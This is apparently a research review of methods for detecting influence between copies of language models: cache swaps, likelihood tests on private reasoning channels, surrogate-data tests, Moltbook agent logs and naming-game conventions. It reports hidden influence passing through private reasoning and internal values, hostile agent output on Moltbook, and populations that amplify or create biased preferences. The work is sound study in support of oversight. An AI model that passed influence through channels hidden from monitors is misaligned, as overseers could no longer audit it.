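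In a larger experiment, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (*When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, 2026) varied whether the receiver needed the message. They gave the sender invented facts that the receiver could not know, then asked the receiver a four-option question about them. Qwen3-8B answered 100% correctly with the real cache and 23% to 25% correctly with a cache containing irrelevant facts. When the cache came from another example, about 64% of answers matched that example's facts, so the receiver used the content even when it was misleading.

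On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could read the whole question, swapping caches between questions changed the accuracy of the Qwen models by less than 2.8 points. In a medical test, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with a cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4. Removing the message without also trying a swap would therefore have suggested that the sender supplied useful medical reasoning. Cheng and colleagues used many more examples than Zhang and Emu, so their small estimate for school mathematics deserves more weight, though differences between the set-ups may also contribute to the gap between the two estimates.

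Swapping messages reveals little about their effect when copies write nearly the same thing. A finer test changes one fact in a message and keeps the rest the same. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026), this shifted the probability of the receiver's target answer by 13.8 percentage points.

### Scoring the same text twice

Researchers can also measure influence without generating a new answer. Lorup (2026), in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, studied a model that alternated between two roles, a proposer and a verifier. Each role reasoned privately and then wrote something public. The test keeps the public text and the verifier's response T fixed, replaces the proposer's private reasoning X with reasoning X′ from another case, and calculates

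Δ = [log P(T | X, public text) − log P(T | X′, public text)] / (number of tokens in T).

If Δ is positive, the original reasoning made the response more likely.

Two simpler measures of leakage failed. The first, a check for shared four-word sequences, indicated leakage in 84% of cases even when the verifier could not read the proposer's private reasoning. Most of the overlap arose because both roles had worked out the same equations and facts, which is the confound expected between copies. For the second, Lorup planted nonsense phrases in the private reasoning, but the verifier never repeated them, even when it could read them. The likelihood test, by contrast, indicated influence in 54.4% of cases when the roles could read each other's private reasoning and 13.6% when they could not.

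Some of the early results arose because the replacement was longer or shorter than the original, which shifted the position of every later token and altered the probabilities. Lorup therefore used replacements of equal length. In three later versions of the model, the proposer's private reasoning still affected the verifier in 24% to 39% of cases, and the verifier's private reasoning affected the proposer in 2% to 7%.

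The remaining influence came through the public text, although its words had not changed. The model calculates internal values for each public word with access to the private reasoning before it, and the verifier reads those values. When Lorup blocked this path, all 13,734 differences fell to exactly zero. Copies that share caches may also have this path, but separate copies that exchange only text don't, because each recalculates the values from the words it receives.

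### Rerunning a recorded history

Researchers can also test whether an early message changed a long interaction by editing the history at a saved point and rerunning the interaction from there. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that claims about the effect of an agent's history need this kind of evidence. A finished transcript can show that an error followed a message, but not whether the error would have happened anyway.

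A saved state has to include everything that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of a language model, in an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. The restored runs always matched one another, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files did not record how far the random-number generator had advanced. Restoring that position removed all the differences.

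Agreement among reruns is therefore not enough to establish the edit's effect. Researchers should also rerun the unedited history and compare the result with the original. If exact repetition is impossible, as it often is with commercial models, they can compare many edited reruns with many unedited ones. The final score was the same in every run of this experiment, so researchers who checked only the score would have missed the problem.

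### Do copies yield more to their own kind?

Shared weights can make copies agree without contact. They could also cause influence, if messages from copies of the same model affected a copy more than other messages did. *LLMs Trust Their Own* tested part of this idea with 12 open-weight models and nine tasks. Each model received the same wrong answer from seven scripted peers, who were labeled as members of the model's own group, labeled as members of another group, or left unlabeled. Models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers were unlabeled.

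| Label | Peers from own group | Peers from other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family (other group: GPT) | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Arbitrary colour | 16.4% | 4.2% |

Conformity rose from 13.3% to 16.4% when peers were labelled as the model's own family, but the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). It became significant when the researchers excluded Llama 3.2 3B, which conformed far more than the other models when peers had no labels and less under every label. Because they excluded it after seeing the results, this is weaker evidence than a planned test would provide. The drop to 6.9% for peers labelled GPT was significant.

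Grouping by arbitrary colour produced a gap of 12 points between the two groups, compared with 9.5 points for grouping by model family. This suggests that the models were responding to the idea of a group rather than to any real relationship between them. When a peer from the other group dissented by giving the correct answer, conformity to the model's own group rose to 21.4%. When the models reasoned before answering, the average differences between groups shrank and were no longer significant.

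Models also seem poor at identifying themselves. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), models without an identity label named their own family in 35% of answers. When the prompt gave them a false label, they repeated it in 78% of answers and named their true family in 11%. An operator could therefore change a line in the prompt to make unrelated models treat one another as members of the same family, or to make copies treat one another as unrelated.

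Even without a label, shared weights might increase influence by making a copy easier to persuade with an argument it would have written itself. Goel and colleagues found that models gave higher marks to similar models, which is consistent with this, though shared mistakes could also explain it. A direct test would take messages from a copy and from a different model, match them for answer and length, and present each message once labeled as a copy's and once as a different model's. Any difference in influence between the two writers under the same label would come from the text, while changing only the label would show the effect of the stated identity. *LLMs Trust Their Own* uses scripted peers and tests only the effect of the labels.

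## Testing for influence when only logs exist

An analyst who has only a log cannot remove a message and run the agents again, but can rearrange the log. Surrogate data are recorded data that someone has shuffled or shifted to destroy one kind of dependence and keep the rest. The analyst calculates the same measure, such as transfer entropy, for the real log and for many surrogates. If k of n surrogates score at least as high as the real log, the p-value is

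p = (k + 1) / (n + 1).

If a real log scores higher than all 199 surrogates made by rearranging it, p = 0.005. This result rejects only the null hypothesis that the surrogates represent, so its meaning depends on what the rearrangement destroyed.

### What each rearrangement destroys

| Rearrangement | What it keeps | What it destroys | What a significant result rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle one agent's outputs over the whole log | How often each output occurs | Their order and their alignment with other agents | Unrelated outputs in random order |
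| Shift one agent's whole series in time | Almost all of its order | Alignment with other agents and with shared signals | Unrelated series with the same internal patterns |
| Shuffle one agent's outputs within blocks of time | How often each output occurs in each block | Order and alignment within blocks | Series that are alike only in their slow trends |
| Shuffle outputs among agents within each round | The set of outputs in each round | Which agent gave which output | Interchangeable agents |
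| Shuffle whole rounds, in the same way for every agent | Which outputs occur together | The order of the rounds | Rounds in random order |

*Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) describes the simplest shuffle as a test of whether data could be independent draws from one distribution. This is a poor test of influence, because an agent that tends to repeat itself would give a significant result even if it were alone. *Identification of pressure points in modern power systems using transfer entropy* (2025) describes a surrogate made by cutting a series at a random point and swapping the two parts, which keeps nearly all of the series' internal patterns. This is equivalent to shifting the series and moving the end to the beginning, as researchers did with vulture tracks.

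*Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) used such shifts to test whether a statistical pattern in games of rock-paper-scissors depended on real-time interaction. Averaged over all series, the pattern was not reliably stronger in the real data than in the shifted data, so the structure of each player's own sequence could explain it.

A positive result is harder to interpret, because shifting an agent's series breaks its alignment with shared signals as well as with other agents. When a feed of random bits reaches one isolated copy a step before another, transfer entropy between them can be 0.32 bits without any contact. Shifting the earlier copy's series by ten steps reduces this to about zero, so the real log scores higher than almost every surrogate. Such a result shows the series are synchronised, which could be due to influence or a common cause.

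### Agents that drift

Shifting also gives false positives when agents' behaviour changes over time. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) trained reinforcement-learning agents in two games and tested pairs from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. These agents learn by trial and error, choosing many actions at random at first and fewer as training continues, so the frequencies of their actions drift. At a significance level that should give 5% false positives, shuffling over the whole run gave 100% in one game and 99.95% in the other, and circular shifts gave 100% and 98.2%.

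For example, suppose two isolated copies each answer yes 90% of the time in the first half of a log and 10% in the second half. Their answers have a correlation of 0.64. Shuffling one series over the whole log reduces this to about zero. Shifting it by an eighth of the log reduces it to 0.32, and shifting it by a quarter reduces it to zero. The real log therefore has a higher correlation than most of these surrogate logs. Shuffling separately within each half keeps the correlation at 0.64, the same as in the real log.

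Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend shuffling within blocks of training time, which gave false-positive rates of 5.25% and 5.50%. When they added artificial links of known strength in the first game, the test found 82.5% of them, compared with 58.0% for a method that conditioned on training time. The false-positive rate rose to 9.80% when that game had four learning agents instead of one. The test can also miss influence that builds up slowly, because shuffling within blocks preserves slow trends, whatever their cause.

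The outputs of language-model copies can drift too, because their contexts grow and operators change their instructions. Shuffling within blocks accounts for this slow drift, but not for a shared signal that changes within a block, such as the feed of random bits.

### Redundancy and synergy in a guessing game

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Christoph Riedl used shuffles to study groups whose members exchanged no messages. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The copies did not know the size of the group or see one another's guesses. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

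Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt told copies to use binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt added a different character description for each copy. The third prompt kept the personas and also told copies to think about what others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

Suppose ten copies must each guess a number so that their guesses add up to 87. If they all follow the same binary search, they guess 25, then 12, 6 and 9, for totals of 250, 120, 60 and 90. They are then stuck, because ten guesses of 8 total 80 and ten of 9 total 90. The group can succeed if seven copies guess 9 and three guess 8. Copies that respond identically to the feedback therefore do badly, and the group needs some way for them to differ.

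To look for such differences, Riedl used a method that divides the information two agents, A and B, provide about a target variable Y:

I(A, B; Y) = redundancy + information unique to A + information unique to B + synergy.

Redundant information is available from either agent alone, and synergistic information only from both together. If two copies always give the same answer, and that answer determines Y, all the information is redundant because the second copy adds nothing. If Y is yes only when two random answers differ, all the information is synergistic. Riedl and Rosas note that cloned or perfectly synchronised components can provide only redundant information. They also explain that ordinary mutual information does not determine the sizes of the four parts. Researchers have to choose a definition of redundancy, such as the smaller of the amounts A and B provide separately.

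Riedl estimated the synergy between pairs of agents in predicting their next guesses. A second measure concerned the whole group:

S = I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xk; V′), summed over all agents k.

V is the difference between the group's total and the target, V′ is the same difference in the next round, and Xk is agent k's guess minus an equal share of the target. A positive S means that the group's error predicts its next error better than the sum of the individual guesses' separate contributions does. That sum counts overlapping information more than once, so redundancy can make S negative even in a group with synergy.

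### Three null models for the game

A row shuffle takes a table of guesses, with a row for each round and a column for each agent, and randomly reassigns each round's ten guesses among the agents. Each round's total stays the same, but an agent that usually guesses low no longer does. If the real data differ from the shuffled data, the agents have distinct habits. Personas could produce such habits even if no agent ever responded to another.

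The paper describes its column shuffle in two ways. According to the main text, it shifts agents' series in time, which keeps each agent's own dynamics but breaks the alignment between agents. A significant result would then show that the agents are aligned, which shared feedback could cause without any interaction. According to the appendix, it shuffles blocks of rounds jointly for all agents, which keeps each round's guesses together and mainly destroys the order of the rounds. A group whose totals alternate between too high and too low could then give a significant result just because each copy responds to the feedback. Riedl compared the main results with block-shuffled data, so the appendix description probably applies to them.

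The functional null is a simulated group whose members follow a fixed binary search. Riedl removed the behaviour expected from such a group and tested what remained. This test is stricter because it directly accounts for a common response to feedback. But GPT-4.1 copies at temperature 1 may depart from an exact binary search for reasons unrelated to coordination, such as a tendency to choose certain numbers more often.

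The table shows four of the results. The first row gives the share of groups with significant synergy between pairs, and the others give p-values for all groups with the same prompt. For each analysis, Riedl sorted the guesses into two or three bins by size.

| Analysis | Plain | Persona | Think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair synergy, raw data, two bins | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Group measure, time trend removed, two bins | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
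| Pair synergy, time trend removed, three bins | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
| Pair synergy, functional null, three bins | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Under the functional null, only the prompt to think about others gives a significant result (p = 0.025). Riedl concludes that only groups given this prompt show complementary behaviour that shared trends and independent responses to feedback don't explain, and attributes the p-value of 0.991 to the low power of the analysis with three bins. The evidence for this conclusion is fragile, because changing the null model moves this prompt from the weakest of the three results to the strongest, and its p-value of 0.025 would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three prompts. An analysis of only the first ten rounds, in which the group measure was again significant only for this prompt (p = 0.028), gives some support.

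The same prompt made groups more predictable. Three agents' guesses together provided information about the group's next error only with this prompt, and they provided no more than the best pair among them. Riedl attributes this to the agents aligning with the group's feedback and not with particular partners, which a common cue would also produce. The three prompts did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target.

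Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so differences between conditions are effects of the prompts, but the prompts need not have made the copies influence one another. For example, a copy told to complement the group might guess slightly below the midpoint in every round, whatever the others do.

### A combined test of 600 runs

With the group measure, only about 3.5% of individual runs had a p-value below 0.05, although chance alone should produce about 5%. Yet a test that combined the p-values from all 600 runs was highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶). Riedl used Fisher's method, which calculates

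X = −2 × Σ ln p(i)

and compares X with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per run. These results are compatible. If every one of 600 runs had a p-value of 0.25, none would be significant by itself, but the combined p-value would be about 10⁻¹⁷. Many slightly low values can count for more than a few very low ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, a similar share of runs was significant (3.3%), but the combined p-value was 1.

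The combined test rejects the claim that the null model is correct for every run. It doesn't show that a typical group was coordinated, or by how much. It also accumulates small errors in the null model. If the shuffle destroys a pattern that independent copies would also produce, such as alternating between high and low totals, every run's p-value will be slightly too low, and the combined p-value can become extremely small. Running more groups would make this worse.

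### Is shared feedback a cue or a channel?

The feedback is both a common cause and a channel, but copies can influence one another through it mainly when the total is close to the target. When the target is 87 and all ten copies guess 25, the total is 250. If one copy guesses 0 instead, the total falls to 225 and the feedback is still "too high", so no copy can influence the others by changing its guess alone. When all ten guess 9, the total is 90. If one copy guesses 5 instead, the total falls to 86 and the feedback changes to "too low", so the others will probably raise their next guesses.

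Papadopoulos and Psannis had the same problem when they tested agents linked by a public signal. Their method detected 593 of 600 linked pairs, but the signal was both a common input to the agents and the path between them. They therefore relied on artificial links to measure the method's sensitivity.

The log of the guessing game allows a more direct comparison between rounds whose total was just above the target and rounds whose total was just below it. The guesses are nearly the same in both, but the feedback is opposite, so a difference in the next guesses is probably an effect of the feedback. A new experiment could separate the effect of the cue from that of the channel by giving each group the feedback recorded from another group with the same target. The copies would still share a cue, but their guesses could not affect it.

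### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has produced much larger logs. Like Reddit, it has posts, comments, votes and communities. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) uses a dataset of about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the site's first eight months. About 185,000 agents posted or commented in that period, but the number active each week fell by more than 90% from its peak of 124,000.

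The agents have a lot in common, though they are not all copies of one model. All of them run on an open-source program called OpenClaw. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Without Function* that this program regularly fetches instructions from Moltbook's server and follows them. Agents may also share an operator. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation in which the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million registered accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that almost all of the 106,916 accounts on the social network X that were linked to agents had only one agent each. Both findings may be right, because most registered agents never posted and one person can have several X accounts.

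*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) compared the network of replies with randomised networks and found that it differed significantly in several respects. This rejects one particular kind of random replying. It does not show that replies changed any agent's behaviour, and a feed that shows many agents the same few posts could also produce such differences.

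### Interaction without influence

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether commenting on a post changes what an agent writes later. They measured how similar the agent's 20 posts before the comment, and its 20 posts after, were to the post it had commented on. As a baseline, they did the same with random posts from the same day. In both cases the changes in similarity centred on zero, and the two distributions largely overlapped. They called this "interaction without influence".

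The baseline controls for topics that occupied the whole site on a given day, but not for an agent's reasons for choosing a post. If agents comment on posts that match what they have just been writing about, the similarity is unusually high before the comment and will tend to fall afterward. That fall could cancel out a real effect of the post. Averaging over 20 posts also hides brief effects. If a post raised the similarity of an agent's next post by 0.2 and had no effect on the following 19, the average would rise by only 0.01.

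A full comparison requires 40 posts by one agent, but the dataset collected by Zerhoudi and colleagues has about 11 posts per author. The result therefore mostly concerns unusually active accounts. Some of these may be scripts that repeat a template, since automated posts for creating crypto tokens made up 64% of the posts in Moltbook's largest community.

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents learn from votes. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the most favourable votes and the three with the least favourable, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer to the successful ones. The results looked the same when they shuffled the votes among the ten posts. This shuffle suits the question because it keeps everything the agent wrote in the original order.

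However, the agents may never have seen the votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of post authors never commented in their own threads, and that the regular checklist did not tell agents to look at responses to their posts until about 1 March. Li and colleagues published their results in February, before that change. The test therefore provides little evidence of how agents would respond to votes they had read.

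Li and colleagues attribute the agents' steady behaviour to their models or initial prompts. This is plausible, but they did not compare agents with known models or prompts.

### Does hostility spread within a thread?

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about emotion. They collected over a million posts and three million comments by 148,000 agents, and used a language model to label each text as hostile or not. Of the comments under non-hostile posts, 3.6% were hostile, compared with 13.7% under hostile posts. Of the comments that followed an early comment, 11.1% were hostile if the early comment was not, and 25.9% if it was. They concluded that conflict is contagious.

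This need not contradict the finding of interaction without influence, because replies within a thread could be affected even if an agent's later posts are not. But topic could also explain the pattern. Suppose 8% of threads concern a heated topic, and a quarter of all posts and comments in them are hostile, compared with 2% in other threads. Suppose also that commenters ignore the tone of the post. Hostile comments would then make up 14.0% of comments under hostile posts and 3.4% under other posts, almost the same figures as in *MoltNet*. Tone does vary widely by topic on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled 35.6% of political content as toxic but only 0.5% of content about technology.

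Repeated comments by the same agent could also account for some of the effect of early comments. In 39.5% of threads with comments, one agent other than the original author wrote more than half of the comments. An agent whose prompt makes it hostile may write several hostile comments in a row, which would look like contagion unless the analyst excluded repeated comments by the same agent. Feng and colleagues report no control for topic, model or prompt, so their figures establish an association but not its cause.

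Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret similar data in the opposite way. They infer that toxicity comes mainly from the commenters, because only 29.8% of toxic comments were replies to toxic posts, while 61.0% of safe comments were replies to safe posts. But toxic items made up only 3.1% of all posts and comments, and safe items 39.2%. Toxic comments therefore appeared under toxic posts nearly ten times as often as the overall share would suggest, and safe comments under safe posts only about 1.6 times as often. This comparison is rough because the overall shares combine posts and comments, but it suggests a strong association between the toxicity of posts and that of their comments.

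Broader measures of sentiment show a weaker association. In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) found that 29.7% of replies to negative posts and comments were negative, compared with 19.6% of all comments. Most of the other replies were neutral, which they call neutralisation. Post sentiment correlated almost equally with comment sentiment on the same day and on the next day, which they take as a sign that negativity hardly spreads from day to day. A slow trend in both posts and comments would also make the two correlations similar, so this comparison cannot separate contagion from a common cause.

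A more informative shuffle would swap comments only between threads in the same community, on the same topic and at about the same time, and only between agents with the same model and similar prompts. If hostile comments were still more common under hostile posts in the real data than in the shuffled data, topic and author would be less likely explanations.

### When everyone's instructions change

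Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 41 archived versions of Moltbook's instruction files and found six changes in 40 days. They compared activity before and after each change, usually over seven days on each side. Three of the largest differences followed new limits for newcomers, a ban on crypto promotion in the main community, and a redesign of the regular checklist.

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
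|---|---|---|---|
| Limits for newcomers, 8 February | Actions on an agent's first day | 32.91 | 3.96 |
| Ban on crypto promotion, 14 February | Crypto posts per day in the main community | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| New checklist, about 1 March | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that firm limits changed behaviour immediately, whereas general advice had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. But every agent got the same changes, so there was no control group, and other things changed at the same time. Crypto posts fell by 83% after the ban, but their share of posts in that community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Other posts there must therefore have fallen by about 79%, so the ban itself may have had little effect.

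The limits allowed newcomers three posts and 20 comments on their first day. The average number of posts hardly changed and stayed above three, at 3.57, while the average for all other actions combined fell from about 29 to 0.4. A limit of 20 comments would not reduce the average that far unless few newcomers commented at all. Different kinds of accounts may have been joining, because the change came just before a wave of token creation. Feng and colleagues recorded 356,389 token-creation posts on 9 February, 96% of that day's posts. Accounts that joined to create tokens would post but have little reason to comment.

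The drop in posting after the new checklist is easier to connect with the checklist's wording, which told agents not to post just because time had passed. But the evidence for the drop is only four days of data, and posting had more than doubled after another change on 25 February, so part of the drop may be the end of a temporary surge.

The cause of each jump hardly matters for a test of influence, because a new rule and a wave of new accounts can both change the behaviour of many agents at once without any agent affecting another. Shifting one agent's log in time moves its jump away from everyone else's, so the real log looks unusually synchronised by comparison. Shuffling within the periods between known changes keeps the jumps in place, but this requires a record of when each change took effect.

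### What a log has to record

Logs from Moltbook lack much of the information needed to test the explanations above. In the data collected by Zerhoudi and colleagues, only 1.5% of agents named a model in their profile, and profiles may be wrong or out of date. A log should record the exact model version and sampling settings for every output. An analyst could then compare agents that share a model separately from agents that use different models, and check whether a sudden change coincided with an update.

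The log should record each agent's full context, including its instructions, history, tool results and messages, and label the source of each part. An analyst can then compare outputs produced under the same instructions and topic but with different messages from other agents. If the same model version is still available, the analyst can also test a message's influence by removing it and running the agent again.

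Posting times alone do not establish whether one post is a response to another, because the later poster may have last read the feed before the earlier post appeared. Logs should therefore record when each agent received a message and when it began to write, using one clock for all agents. The timestamps should have fine resolution, since 26% of the gaps between actions were shorter than a second among the 100 most active long-running agents that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined. Logs should also include the exact time of every instruction change. Zerhoudi and colleagues could date the new checklist only to about 1 March, because the archive first captured it on 5 March.

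Finally, a log should list every message that entered an agent's context, including those it did not answer, because an agent may read a post without commenting on it. The log should also record how the site chose what to show each agent. If the site selected some posts at random and stored the probability of each selection, an analyst could compare agents that saw a post with agents that could have seen it but did not. On average, the two groups would have the same models, instructions and interests, so a reliable difference in what they wrote next would be an effect of the post.

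## The dispute over conventions in populations of copies

A convention, such as driving on the left, is a pattern of behaviour that a community shares although another would have worked equally well. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether copies of a language model can form conventions by interacting, or only seem to because they share weights and training data. The dispute concerns laboratory populations in which, unlike on Moltbook, the experimenters know exactly what each copy has read.

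### The naming game

Researchers often study conventions with the naming game, in which agents without a leader must agree on a name for something. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes the classical version, in which simple programs keep lists of words. A speaker sends a listener a random word from its list. If the listener already has that word, both delete all their other words; otherwise, the listener adds it. When random pairs keep doing this, the whole population ends up with one word.

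*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) replaced these programs with copies of a language model. In the main set-up, 24 copies chose from ten letters. A program repeatedly picked two copies at random, and each chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. A copy's prompt contained the rules and its last five rounds, including its partners' choices. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a population, so no copy could see how common a letter was. The program also shuffled the list of letters before every choice so no letter could benefit from its position.

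Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each settled on a single letter by the fifteenth round, while Llama 2 took longer. Llama 3 populations of up to 200 copies also reached agreement.

Other experiments offered only the letters Q and M. Copies with empty memories chose each about half the time, but populations settled on M more often than on Q. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, meaning that a population tends to settle on one option more than its members' initial preferences would predict. To test how firmly populations held to a convention, they gave every copy a memory of agreement on one letter, then added committed agents that always chose the other.

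| Model | First choices that were M | Runs that settled on M | Committed agents needed to replace Q | Committed agents needed to replace M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 1 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 0 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 11 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

The evidence of collective bias is strong for the three Llama models but weak for Claude. If both letters were equally likely to win, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would occur in about 8% of experiments. Claude populations also needed the same number of committed agents to replace either letter.

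Newer tests give similar results. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six committed agents in a population of 24 replaced an established convention within 162 interactions. The models that reached agreement did so two to 28 times faster than the classical naming game. Shared preferences may explain part of this speed, since the paper also found that models favoured particular labels.

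### Two objections

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that populations of copies may not have formed conventions spontaneously. They point out that the simulation code contains the classical rule that a match deletes an agent's other words. An agent left with only the matched word is more likely to match on it again, so they consider it trivial that the model repeats the word.

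Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is data leakage, meaning that the test material was already in a model's training data. That data probably included descriptions of coordination games, so the copies may be reproducing a known result. Barrie and Törnberg gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They were less reliable at predicting convergence on a single choice.

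Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game with unusual symbols would help, because its structure would still be recognisable. They would find an entirely new game more convincing, though researchers would have to show that it captured something about human behaviour. Otherwise, they see no solution without strict control over the training data.

### The reply

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend the deletion rule as a standard part of the naming game. They argue that it helps a pair agree but does not explain how pairs that start with different words reach a common one.

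They also asked eight models, five times each, whether the game involved a single opponent or a whole population, and every answer was a single opponent. Most research on naming games concerns populations, so they take this as a sign that the models were not relying on that research. They add that the strategy the models recommended would hinder general agreement, because pairs that kept repeating their first successful word would remain divided.

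Their other arguments come from the original experiment. Different words won in different runs, and committed minorities could overturn a consensus. Llama 3.1 populations even abandoned Q for M without any committed agents. They argue that none of this fits a model following a script towards a predetermined convention.

The deletion rule is not essential. Ashery and colleagues describe it as part of the theoretical model they used for comparison, and their record of the copies' choices includes memories in which a failed round precedes a successful one. A later study by the same group specifies a memory that loses only its oldest round, and most populations in that study still reached agreement.

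### What a shared prior can explain

In its simplest form, a shared prior is a fixed probability for each letter. Copies that always chose Q and M with equal probability would match in about half of all rounds, however long they played. Such a prior can explain one result, that populations of Llama 3 copies always settled on A when they could choose from the whole alphabet. Most copies already chose A when their memories were empty, so they would have largely agreed even without contact.

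A fixed prior cannot explain the Claude results, because copies within a run agreed almost completely but some runs settled on Q and others on M. A common cause could produce this pattern only if all copies in a run shared it and it differed between runs, like the shared identifiers in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues. The prompts, as described, contained nothing of that kind except the history of play.

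The committed agents provide more direct evidence, because the experimenters changed what some agents wrote and left the other copies' weights and rules alone. For three of the four models, populations that had agreed on Q kept it when there were no committed agents, so the switch to M can be attributed to those agents. The switch can't be attributed this way for Llama 3.1, whose populations left Q even without committed agents. That result counts against the idea that copies follow a script of keeping an established convention. It isn't evidence of influence, though, because a preference for M in the shared weights could have led each copy to abandon Q independently.

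Copies that recognise the game can still influence each other. If they learned from game theory texts to repeat a successful choice and to follow their partner after a failure, training would explain why they respond to partners, but each copy's next letter would still depend on what its partner chose. Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention that economics students are more likely to reach equilibrium in coordination games. The origin of the strategy matters to anyone who wants to use copies as a model of human society, but not to the narrower question of whether one copy's output changes another's.

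### How a neutral first choice leads to a biased population

Ashery and colleagues recorded how Llama 3.1 responded to different histories. Comparing two histories in which the partner played different letters is like changing the partner's message. A copy that had played Q in its only previous round chose M 95.1% of the time if its partner had played M, but 0.3% of the time if its partner had played Q.

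If a copy that plays Q meets one that plays M, and each adopts the other's letter, there is still one of each. Agreement therefore requires copies to sometimes keep their own letter, and here they kept M more often than Q. A copy that had succeeded with Q and then met a partner playing M switched to M 93.6% of the time. A copy that had succeeded with M and then met a partner playing Q switched to Q 84.1% of the time and kept M the other 15.9%. If these two copies had met each other, the expected number playing M afterwards would be 0.936 + 0.159 = 1.095, up from 1. The probabilities change as memories grow longer, but a small advantage of this kind can add up over hundreds of meetings.

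The copies' slight preference for M comes from their shared weights. At their third interaction, copies chose M 56.3% of the time, averaged over the eight most likely histories. Their partners had chosen Q and M about equally often until then, so a single copy would have developed nearly the same preference with a partner that chose by coin flip. But that copy would not have settled on M, because it would have kept adjusting to the coin flips. Contact between copies turned the slight preference into agreement on M in all 40 runs, so the collective bias depends on both contact and shared weights.

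This also shows why a first choice made with an empty memory is a poor measure of the common cause. With two words and a memory of up to five rounds, a copy can have

(4⁶ − 1) / 3 = 1,365

different memories, counting the empty one. Each has its own probability of leading to M, and all copies of a model share all 1,365 probabilities. A test of first choices measures only one of them. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) uses a first-round check to help ensure that conventions reflect interaction and not a strong initial preference for a symbol. Such a check can't detect preferences that appear only once a copy has some experience.

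Ashery and colleagues gave the base version of Llama 3.1 two random strings, here called A and B. With an empty memory, it chose B with a probability of 50.6%. After one round, this rose to between 53.4% and 71.3%, depending on what happened in that round. The partner's choice made little difference. Seeing B instead of A raised the probability of B by 5.1 percentage points if the copy had played A and lowered it by 2.4 points if the copy had played B. Ashery and colleagues describe the result as a strong collective bias, but isolated copies given an invented history would show most of the same shift. Isolated copies whose prompts contain random partner choices would be a better baseline than the first choice.

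### Populations that amplify, create or reverse preferences

In August 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a larger study by the same group, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). Flint was credited as Ashery in the earlier experiment. The researchers obtained four models' choice probabilities in every possible memory state and stored them as a policy. They then simulated populations by drawing choices from the policy instead of running the model again, which let them study thousands of copies.

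The stored policies closely matched live answers in the cases tested. The 2025 preprint of *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* compared each of 64 stored probabilities for Phi-4 with 1,000 live answers. Four differed significantly at the 5% level, and about three would be expected to by chance alone.

The study used eleven pairs of words with social associations, such as "man" and "woman". In populations of 24, interaction could change preferences in three ways, each of which occurred with both Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o:

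- **Amplification:** copies initially favoured "Mexican" over "American", and populations favoured it more strongly.
- **Creation:** copies had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but populations favoured "African".
- **Reversal:** copies initially favoured "straight" over "gay", but populations favoured "gay".

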